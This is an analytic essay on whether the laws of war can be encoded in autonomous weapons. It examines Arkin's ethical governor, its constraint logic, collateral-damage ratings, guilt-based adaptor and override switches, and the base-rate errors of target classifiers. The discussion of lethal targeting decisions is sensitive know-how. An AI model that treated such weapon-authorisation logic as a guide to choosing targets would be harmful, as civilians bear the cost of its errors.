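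The reply to the first argument works only for part of the law. Applying "excessive", "feasible" and "reasonable" requires the kind of judgement that Purves and colleagues think nobody can codify. The Martens clause, which the December text repeats, goes further because it refers directly to humanity and public conscience. Their objection is therefore strong against a weapon that decides by itself whether an attack is proportionate, but has little force against one that stays within an area and a time limit that a person chose after making that judgement.

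### Brazil's proposal for a shared vocabulary

States and engineers can encode a rule in the same way only if they mean the same thing by its terms. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that lists the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, along with axioms that software can reason with. One axiom might be that every engagement has exactly one person who authorised it.

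In 2017 the IEEE, a professional body of engineers that publishes technical standards, set up a working group to write an ontology for ethically driven robots, which became the standard IEEE 7007-2021. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) write in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* that such ontologies can provide a framework for meeting safety or ethical requirements.

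In 2025 Brazil gave the expert group a working paper on possible uses of this standard. Its title, as Reaching Critical Will lists it, describes the standard as a "building block" for confidence-building measures and for developing and using autonomous weapons. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanging information, that make states less suspicious of one another. With a common vocabulary, for instance, two states could tell each other which limits their weapons enforce without sharing code, and both would know what counted as an engagement.

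Many military and legal terms would first have to be added to the standard, because StandICT.eu's *IEEE 7007* describes it as covering robotics and automation without considering any particular application. Its axioms are written in a formal language called Common Logic, and few delegations in Geneva know enough formal logic to follow them. A vocabulary also cannot settle disagreements about substance. It can define "civilian harm" and "military advantage" as separate quantities, but states would still have to choose *k*.

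### What drafters could do, and the price

Drafters of a future legal instrument could make some of its rules much easier to encode. The simplest step would be to require anyone activating an autonomous weapon to first set a maximum area, duration and number of engagements, both in the software and in a written record. The instrument would not have to fix these limits itself. Fixed limits would be even easier to program, but a limit of two hours may be far too long over a city and too short over open sea.

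Even the milder version would meet resistance. At the September session, China called the wording on duration and area "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. Denmark welcomed the removal of the reference to the number of engagements.

Drafters could also define what they want machines to count, state whether a limit applies to each drone or to the whole group, and require a weapon not to fire when it lacks the information to check a limit. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would help programmers, because they can list models of tank in advance but not what someone will be using a lorry for on a given day. The restriction would also prevent the weapons from attacking some lawful targets.

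States could also agree on examples. UNODA lists a field manual from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions to guide a state's legal analysis. If states agreed on answers and annexed them to an instrument, engineers could use them as test cases for their software. But governments that cannot agree on the wording of a rule would find it hard to agree on whether a particular strike was lawful.

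Precise wording would cause the most trouble in the negotiations, because every definition gives some government a reason to object, while vague words let governments with different practices accept the same sentence. On 3 September, In den Bosch told the group that he now used "material" throughout the text because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript. "Material" is no easier to program, however. Two days earlier, Ukraine's delegate had said that leaving "control" and "judgement" without full definitions can be a deliberate strategy, provided that states adopt it "with our eyes open".

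Exact limits are also easy to get around. An army that wants nine attacks from a weapon limited to three can launch three such weapons. A commander may also come to think that an attack is lawful because the software allowed it. For these reasons, the requirement to set and record limits before activation seems to be the best compromise. The machine has limits to check, a named person still makes the judgement, and states have to agree on a procedure instead of a number.

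## The ethical governor: checking each use of force against the rules

A limit of two hours or three attacks can be written in one line of logic, but Ronald Arkin wanted a weapon to check a much longer list of rules, many of them from the laws of war, each time it was about to fire. He called the component that does this the ethical governor, and in 2009 he built a prototype with two of his students at Georgia Tech, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They tested it only in a simulator, but they described it in enough detail that a reader can follow a single decision from the sensors to the weapon and see who made each legal judgement.

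### Between the software and the weapon

The ethical governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe bounds. It sits between the weapon and the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes actions such as flying on or releasing a bomb. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) call it a "bolt-on component" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It does not look for targets or plan the mission, so in principle a manufacturer could add it to robots that otherwise run quite different software.

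Arkin states the goal formally. Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make, ρ any one of them, and *U* the set of unethical lethal responses, meaning uses of force that break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Then for every response the robot carries out:

ρ ∉ *U*

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". If the control software proposes something in *U*, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which is to do nothing. It then notifies the robot's planning software and the operator.

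*U* contains only lethal actions, so a robot that never fires meets the goal, even if it stands by while the enemy shells a hospital. That bias is sensible for a weapon, but it makes the meaning of "ethical" much narrower than usual. The formula also guarantees nothing by itself, because nobody can list every member of *U*, and the governor has to work out from its constraints whether a given attack belongs to *U*. If the constraints are wrong, the governor will approve unlawful attacks and still appear to meet its goal.

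### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a short record. The example that Arkin and his students published protects cultural landmarks.

| Field | Purpose | Landmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | For the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
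| Full description | For the operator | Ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Sorts constraints by kind, such as discrimination or proportionality | Not given |
| Logical form | The condition the software evaluates | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor uses only the logical form to decide whether to stop an attack. The two descriptions are there so that an operator can find out why the robot refused to fire.

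The logical form is broader than the description, because it forbids attacking any target near cultural property, not only the property itself. The formula also makes no exception for a landmark that the enemy is fighting from, although such a building can lose its protection. It doesn't specify a distance either, so whoever wrote the code that decides what counts as "proximity" chose one, and that choice probably affects more attacks than anything in the formula.

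The governor reads its constraints from two stores. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that apply on every mission, chiefly those from the laws of war, and two people must authorize any change to them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which may be prohibitions or obligations. Orders to attack therefore never come from long-term memory, which is consistent with the law, since it forbids many attacks but does not require a soldier to shoot anyone.

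The two-key rule prevents a hurried commander from deleting the ban on attacking hospitals. It would also make badly written constraints slower to correct, and the landmark example suggests that some constraints would be badly written.

### From sensor data to permission

The governor works in two stages, which Arkin calls evidential reasoning and constraint application.

The first stage turns data into statements that are either true or false. The robot's recognition software labels each object, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty. Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold for each label. If the threshold for "tank" is 0.9, an object that scores 0.92 counts as discriminated. When an object scores below the threshold, the robot may move to get a better look. The governor combines these results with the mission's boundaries and any intelligence it receives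 over the military network, and posts statements such as "target is within the kill zone" to a shared list. It rebuilds the list whenever the control software proposes an action.

From here on, if an object has been identified as a tank with a certainty of 0.92, the governor treats it as a tank. The remaining eight per cent of doubt has no effect on whether a prohibition applies, so choosing the threshold is a legal judgement about how sure an attacker must be.

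In the second stage, the governor compares the statements with the active constraints. It does so only while somebody has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then takes these steps:

1. If the robot has not discriminated the target sufficiently, it does not fire.
2. If any prohibition is true, it does not fire. It reports the reason and replans.
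3. If no obligation is true, it does not fire.
4. If every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true, it looks for a proportionate way to attack.

Let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the conditions of the prohibitions and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ those of the obligations, with ∨ for "or". The robot may go on to the fourth step only if:

(¬*f*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*f*ₘ) ∧ (*o*₁ ∨ … ∨ *o*ₙ)

A single prohibition stops an attack, however many obligations favour it. The prototype used ordinary true-or-false logic, whose notation is simpler than that of the deontic logic in the previous section. Arkin and colleagues chose it because they thought the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they forbid and require.

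Most soldiers may fire at a lawful target without a specific order to attack it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a robot should need an obligation to attack as well as permission. Somebody must then state in advance what the mission is meant to attack, which makes it easier to say who is responsible. The requirement also guards against gaps in the list of prohibitions.

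This is the best idea in the design, but it has the odd consequence that the robot must fire whenever an obligation applies, nothing forbids the attack, and it can fire proportionately. A soldier can let a lawful target go because the person looks about sixteen or because killing him would achieve nothing. The governor cannot hold fire for such reasons unless somebody wrote them into the mission's rules.

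The governor also has a rule for people who are no longer fighting. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor treats him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. This rule would protect the driver of the rocket truck once the list included a statement that he had surrendered. The recognition software, not the governor, has to determine from a camera image whether he has surrendered.

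### The landmark rule in three cases

Suppose a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers. The mission's orders contain one obligation, to attack such groups inside the kill zone, and the landmark rule is active.

In the first case, the soldiers are standing in a cemetery that the software lists as a cultural landmark. The robot has identified them as targets and they are close to a landmark, so both conditions of the prohibition are met. The governor blocks the attack, even though the obligation to attack also applies.

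Next, suppose the soldiers are in an open field just outside the kill zone. The landmark rule no longer applies because there is no landmark nearby. The obligation doesn't apply either, because it covers only groups inside the zone. The drone therefore doesn't attack, even if nothing in the governor's memory forbids it.

In the third case, the soldiers are in an open field inside the kill zone. No prohibition applies but the obligation does, so the governor looks for a suitable weapon. It may still block the attack if every weapon would do too much damage.

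### Choosing the weapon

The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It discards any position from which the blast would break a prohibition, such as by damaging a hospital, and picks the remaining position with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire. The goal of minimizing harm comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an attacker must try to reduce civilian harm, not just avoid intending it.

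A person rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. The researchers stressed that these values were hypothetical. The table is a version of the proportionality formula in the previous section, but it implies the exchange rate between harm and advantage without stating it. It also sets no absolute limit on collateral damage, since a rating of 5 permits even a high level.

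In the 2009 listing of the algorithm, the step after choosing a weapon was to engage the target, although according to the accompanying text, the governor would block the attack if no proportionate option existed. The listing that Arkin and colleagues published in 2012 includes that check.

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin and his students tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs along a fixed route through two kill zones. The researchers set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

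In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it under the landmark rule and reported which constraint was responsible. The researchers based the scenario on an event in 2006, when American forces decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

The governor did what its designers wanted, but the laws of war probably did not require it. Fighters do not lose their status as fighters by attending a funeral, and an ordinary cemetery is not necessarily protected cultural property. An attack might have been lawful if the expected harm to civilian mourners was not excessive. A commander may have excellent reasons to forbid attacks on funerals, but such a rule belongs with the rules of engagement. The prototype labelled it as law, which would have put it in the store that needs two keys to change.

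In the other, harder scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and the orders included the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor rejected a release position from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital. It kept searching until it found one that spared both buildings, and allowed the attack from there, although the people in the taxi might die.

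What happened to the taxi depended on the military necessity rating, which the researchers had set at 2 for targets in the area. That rating allowed low collateral damage. With a rating of 1, the governor would have had to find a position that harmed no civilians or hold fire. Whoever entered the rating had in effect decided whether attacking the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi, perhaps hours before anyone knew a taxi would be there.

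Both demonstrations show that the logic works as written, but they do not show how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack or block a lawful one, because the researchers assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately. The researchers also invented the weapons data, giving a guided bomb, for example, a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a chain gun 2 per cent. No one compared the governor's decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations, a comparison that Arkin's larger claim would need.

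### Constraints inside each behaviour

The governor is one of four components in Arkin's design. The second, ethical behavioural control, acts before the governor. A robot of this type has many small routines, called behaviours, that turn sensor readings into actions. Arkin wanted to put constraints into each behaviour so that it would propose only lawful actions. The governor would then be a final check, as he explained in an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*.

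Two layers are safer than one only if they fail independently. If both rely on the same camera and map, a hospital missing from the map will get past both. The second layer also remained largely a design. Arkin's (2009) final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, describes implementations of the governor and the other two components, but not of this one.

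### The adaptor: fewer weapons after unexpected harm

The ethical adaptor responds to attacks that cause more damage than expected. It keeps a running total that Arkin calls guilt, though he and his colleagues say the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the damage exceeds the governor's prediction by more than a set margin, the total goes up. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. Only an operator can lower the total during a mission.

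The increase is *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* is a weighted sum of the harm plus a term for the operator's criticism, and *θ* is a threshold set before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the increase is smaller on more important missions. Arkin adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty.

Each class of weapon has a limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. When the total passes a class's limit, the robot can no longer use that class for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches the maximum, which the demonstration set at 100, the robot can't use any of its weapons, but it can continue reconnaissance.

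In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter of medium mission importance dropped a guided bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. The bomb killed two non-combatants and badly damaged a civilian building. The weights were 1 for each non-combatant casualty, 50 for each level by which the robot had underestimated non-combatant casualties, and 25 for each level by which it had underestimated damage to buildings. It had underestimated both by one level, and *θ* and the criticism term played no part. The total therefore rose by:

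0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The helicopter lost its bombs. It attacked a second target with Hellfire missiles, again killed more non-combatants than predicted, and reached 100.

The two deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from errors in the prediction. If the robot had correctly predicted both deaths and the damage, its own assessment would have added no points. The adaptor responds to prediction errors rather than to harm itself. That is defensible, because the governor has supposedly already judged the expected harm acceptable, but it makes the adaptor useless as a check on a governor that accepts too much harm.

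The system gave a civilian's death a weight of 1 and a friendly casualty an infinite weight, so the death of one soldier on its own side would have shut down every weapon. The researchers said they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily, and a different army could change them. Still, these weights are a strange choice for a system meant to protect civilians.

The second attack also shows that taking away the bombs did not correct whatever had made the first prediction wrong. Under Arkin's plan, people would review the mission afterwards and could add new prohibitions, but his team had not built that part. The adaptor is more convincing as a safety device, because it is hard to dispute Arkin and colleagues' argument that a robot that can lay down its arms after unexpected events is better than one that cannot.

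### The responsibility advisor

The last component, the advisor, is meant to ensure that a particular person has accepted responsibility before the robot leaves. The operator logs in with a name, a military identification number and the date of their last training, which the system checks. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The advisor then shows every obligation that could lead the robot to use force, one at a time, along with news reports of relevant past cases. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

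Arkin, Wagner and Duncan tested the advisor on two missions, with one of the experimenters playing a user who did not know the system. One mission was the Taliban funeral. The other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three men who were planting a bomb, and was then told to kill the one who survived. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The test did not measure the advisor's effect on people, and the researchers planned further experiments on whether operators who used it would follow the law more closely. Operators might click past the rules without reading them, as most people have done with a long list of terms.

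The advisor also manages two kinds of override. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin compares the first to a big red button marked "don't shoot", which a single operator can press at any time without reading anything first. The second lets the robot fire when the governor has refused permission.

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
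| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

An override thus reverses whatever the governor has decided, which is dangerous if taken literally. Suppose the governor allows an attack and the operator presses the red button to override it. A moment later a child walks into view, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire. An engineer could easily prevent this by making each override apply to a single decision, or by building two separate switches.

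Allowing a forbidden attack is deliberately difficult. It takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who must send separate messages in the right order. The operator must read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then notifies lawyers in the US armed forces and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues regard the robot from then on as an extension of the soldiers who overrode it, and hold those soldiers fully responsible.

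They justify the override with Walzer's argument that a leader may have to break the laws of war to avert an "imminent catastrophe". The law has no such exception. Its rules already take military necessity into account, and a commander who bombs a hospital that is still protected commits a war crime however desperate he is. A better reason for an override is that the governor may be mistaken. For example, its map may still show a school in a building that the enemy turned into a barracks a year ago. A safer design would let two people correct the map and have the governor check the attack again, but would not let them cancel the rule.

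Arkin and colleagues seem to have had doubts about this override themselves. They generally advise against using it, and write that it "may be wise to omit it entirely" so that operators cannot use it to violate the law. They also insist that a robot should refuse an unethical order. In the 2007 survey by Arkin's project, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties from the United States or western Europe who knew a lot about computers, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public at large thinks.

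### Objections and replies

People write the constraints before the mission, and war produces situations they did not foresee. In the interview with Weng, Arkin responded to this objection by saying that nobody should try to encode all the laws of war. He would give the robot one narrow job, such as clearing a building or finding snipers, and only the rules relevant to that job. He would use it only in intense fighting between states, not in counter-insurgency. He also ruled out learning during a mission because he feared the robot would start to broaden its definition of a target.

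This reply makes the design more plausible, but the robot now complies only with a short list of rules, in a place where a commander has judged that the list is enough, rather than with the laws of war in general. Most of the legal responsibility therefore stays with the commander. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the demonstrations, since the Taliban funeral took place during a counter-insurgency, the kind of war Arkin would exclude.

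Two philosophers raised objections about responsibility. Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for what a fully autonomous robot does. Arkin and colleagues reply that the advisor makes responsibility explicit at every step. Andreas Matthias pointed out that an operator cannot predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning. Arkin and colleagues reply that their constraints are written in symbols that people can inspect, and that any changes take place between missions, when the advisor can show them to the operator.

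The answer to Matthias works for the constraints. But the software that recognises a tank or a surrendering soldier is not among the components they describe as ethical, and their reply offers no way to inspect it. If that software learned from examples, an operator could read every rule in the governor and still be unable to predict what the robot would attack. The answer to Sparrow is weaker. A signature shows who agreed to take the blame, but Sparrow objected that it is unfair to blame people for something beyond their control, and typing their name doesn't give them more control.

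The most serious problem is that the governor depends on accurate inputs. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that reliably telling targets apart was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected robots to eventually do it better than people.

Missing information affects obligations and prohibitions differently. If the robot fails to detect something that an obligation requires, it holds its fire, which is usually safe. But suppose a small shrine is not on the map and the camera does not recognise it. The governor then has no statement about a landmark, so the landmark prohibition comes out false, just as it would in an empty desert. If an obligation applies, the governor allows the robot to fire.

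Programmers could reduce this problem within Arkin's framework by making the robot hold fire unless it had evidence that someone had recently surveyed the area and found nothing protected there. The robot would then refuse many more attacks, including lawful ones, and an army might decide it was not worth buying.

### What became of the project

Arkin published the full design in May 2009 in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and that September he reported to the Army Research Office that his team had completed all its goals. He told Communications of the ACM that after handing in such a project, you "get little or no feedback". It was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the design. The Army had given him much less money than he had received for earlier defence projects, which he suggested might reflect its level of interest. He told Weng that the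 project ended around 2010 and that the prototype was never meant for real weapons, though he hoped others would take up its core ideas.

Arkin later used the governor in health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face so that it no longer shows emotion, which can damage the patient's relationship with their caregiver. With money from the National Science Foundation, his group developed an "intervening" governor for a robot that sits with the two of them. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war, and the robot steps in if, for example, the patient and caregiver start shouting at each other. By early 2017 the group was testing it with people aged 50 or over who did not have the disease.

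In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner describe a later project on what a robot should do when different ethical theories recommend different actions. That question did not arise for the military governor because its rules came from the laws of war and a commander's orders.

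## Telling fighters from civilians and weighing harm

In Arkin's simulations, the governor received correct facts about its targets. A real weapon would have to infer them from its sensor data. Sharkey (2012) therefore dismisses the governor as a "back-end system" in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. The governor relied on other software, which nobody had yet written, to tell a baby from a wounded soldier or a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wants a ban on robots that select and kill people by themselves.

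Recognition software has improved greatly since then, and a good current system with a clear picture would not mistake the grandmother for a tank. Telling a fighter from a civilian is harder, because the difference often can't be seen in any picture.

### What a sensor can establish

Suppose a drone films a man digging beside a road at night. If he is burying a bomb for one side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the other side may attack him. Nobody may attack him if he is clearing an irrigation ditch, though the film could look the same. If he did bury a bomb, he may still regain his protection from attack once he has finished and gone home. An analyst might work out what he was doing by learning who owns the field, whether local farmers water their crops at night, and where he had been that afternoon.

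Sharkey wrote that robots lacked three things they needed to tell fighters from civilians. Their sensors could detect a human but reveal little else about him. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers rely on. He expected that within fifty years robots would achieve at most limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances.

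That forecast was much too pessimistic. Software can now pick out weapons, uniforms and raised arms in video, and AI models can answer sensible questions about what is happening in a scene. The missing definition also matters less, because developers can train software on examples people have labelled. But to label the man by the road correctly, an analyst needs to know what he was doing there, and if analysts guess, software trained on their labels will reproduce the guesses.

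Surrender and injury add another difficulty because they can turn a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to surrender and get medical help. But an attacker also moves towards enemy lines, and a soldier lying still may be taking aim.

Objects built for war are easier to identify. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of one type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But the ICRC warns that a weapon set to target utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

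An attack may still be unlawful when the weapon has correctly identified a military target. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the source if it finds no match. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. An enemy military radar is a lawful target wherever it stands, although Sharkey treats this limitation as a failure of distinction. The presence of children in the school makes the attack a problem of proportionality and precautions, and the Harpy has no means of detecting them.

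### How certain is certain enough

A recognition program usually produces a score rather than a yes or no, and Arkin's governor treated an identification as a fact once its score passed a threshold. The law sets no numerical threshold. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that doubt forbids an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the value of the target, the danger to the attacker's own troops and the likelihood of a second chance. He would accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district.

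Schmitt thinks engineers could in theory build software to compute the doubt about whether a person is a lawful target, though he expects it to be very difficult. The likelihood that the person is a lawful target would fall if sensors detected a child and rise if they detected someone carrying or firing a weapon. Operators would set the acceptable level of doubt for each mission. Firing at soldiers is strong evidence that someone is a lawful target, but carrying a weapon is much weaker evidence, because shepherds and shopkeepers in many countries own rifles.

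Whatever the threshold, the same software can give very different results in different places. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a small town are fighters. A classifier, which is software that sorts things into categories, finds 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28 per cent of the 68 people it flags are fighters.

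Let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged people who really are fighters is:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. The table keeps both fixed and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
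|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

A weapon with this classifier could work well against soldiers in a trench but fail disastrously if the same soldiers scattered into a town.

The effect also makes certainty scores misleading. If developers tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters. They might then have it display a certainty score of 0.95 for each person it flagged, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. In the town with 20 fighters, the correct figure would be 0.28, but the software would still display 0.95 and the operator would get no warning.

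To make 95 per cent of the flags correct in that town, the developers would have to cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, while still finding 19 fighters. Raising the threshold would get them part of the way. A stricter setting might find only 12 of the fighters but flag only 0.5 per cent of the civilians, or about five people instead of 49. Even then, nearly three in ten of the people flagged would be civilians.

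The weapon could also check a target more than once. Schmitt notes that modern sensors can watch a potential target for a long time and intercept communications. If the errors in a second check were independent of those in the first, requiring both to agree would reduce the civilians flagged from 49 to two or three, and the classifier would still find 18 fighters. But a man with a drainpipe on his shoulder will still look like a man with a rocket launcher in the next frame, so a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted call, helps more than extra pictures.

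The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and a nervous sentry in a town full of civilians will also be wrong about most of the people he suspects. But commanders do not usually search a whole population at random. Good intelligence about one farmhouse raises the share of fighters among the people a weapon examines, which is a strong reason to have a person decide where it searches.

### Estimating harm and judging it

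Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, which it called "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children in which such software limits the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's governor addressed the easy problem by searching for a weapon and a release point, but most of the hard one fell to whoever rated the target's military necessity.

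Schmitt describes the American procedure for estimating harm. Planners consider the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely people are to be inside. Schmitt thinks a machine could usually do this as reliably as the planners, because the procedure already relies heavily on algorithms.

A machine that is as reliable as a human may still not be very reliable. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in the New York Times Magazine on their ground investigation of 103 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq. One in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from poor or outdated intelligence. Software could make the same mistakes about who is in a house, even if it calculated the blast perfectly.

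Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to be able to make robust assessments of military advantage soon, because it depends so much on context. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front.

Schmitt's solution is for people to set a limit on civilian harm beforehand. Headquarters might decide that an attack on a tank may be expected to kill at most one civilian. The weapon could raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or lower it if the tank was driving away from the front. Since the people setting the limit don't know the details of each attack, Schmitt says that it must be very conservative and that operators must be able to change it as the war develops.

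People would thus make the judgement in advance, for a whole class of attacks. But Sharkey thinks an accountable commander with experience and knowledge of the situation must weigh each decision and consider whether a strike would turn the local population against the army. A limit set for tanks in general would treat a tank that is shelling a village the same as one that has run out of fuel, unless someone had foreseen the difference.

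According to the ICRC, several states assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of each part separately. Destroying one radar may achieve little alone but a lot within an operation to break through the enemy's air defences. The ICRC accepts this approach if the strikes belong together and the operation has defined limits. Otherwise, the user must justify each strike separately. When a weapon is circling over its fifth radar, its sensors cannot detect whether headquarters has called off the rest of the operation.

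In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, is more optimistic than either of them. He denies that targeting decisions involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. If that is right, a machine needs only enough information and a correct statement of the rules. But he attaches three conditions: the weapon must constantly receive new information about military advantage, states must agree on how to interpret certain rules when a machine carries out the attack, and somebody must settle how to compare the machine's performance with that of people.

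His main claim is hard to reconcile with the bakery strike, where two programmers agreed on every fact and still reached opposite results. The claim is more plausible if a machine only has to stay within the range of decisions a reasonable commander could make, which it could do with a very low limit on civilian harm.

Sassòli's demand for constant updates cannot be met when the enemy is jamming a weapon's communications, because the weapon will not receive updates such as a change in the front line. A designer could make the permitted civilian harm shrink as the last update gets older, until the weapon attacks only where none is expected. This would be simple to program, but the army would have to forgo some attacks just when autonomy was most useful.

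Sharkey and Schmitt disagree mainly about whether a limit set in advance is good enough, and less about what machines can do. Such a limit is probably good enough for a column of tanks in open country, but probably not in a city, where the number of people near a target can change from one minute to the next and the weapon often cannot see through walls.

### How well soldiers do

A weapon with these faults might still make fewer mistakes than a person. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) compare the two directly, and use "techno-pessimists" for scholars who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law. Replying to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubts that the two sides will ever agree about what these weapons could achieve.

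Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is the US Army's survey of troops in Iraq, published as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. It was the first of these surveys to include questions on battlefield ethics. Besides the low levels of respect for non-combatants, Arkin quotes these results:

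| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen per cent also agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels.

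These results are bad, but people have overstated them. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* reports the first row as showing that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines "would not report" a comrade, but some of the troops who did not agree that they would report him may have been undecided.

More importantly, the team measured attitudes and admitted misconduct. The 10 per cent who said they had mistreated non-combatants had either damaged property unnecessarily or hit or kicked someone. None of the findings Arkin quotes gives the rate at which soldiers mistook civilians for fighters, which is the number to compare with a classifier's 5 per cent. Some troops may have hidden misconduct even though the survey was anonymous. The survey also covers one counter-insurgency in one very violent year, and Arkin would keep his robots out of counter-insurgencies.

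Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped in the murder of non-combatants. These figures count witnesses and killers together, so they don't show how many men took part in the killing.

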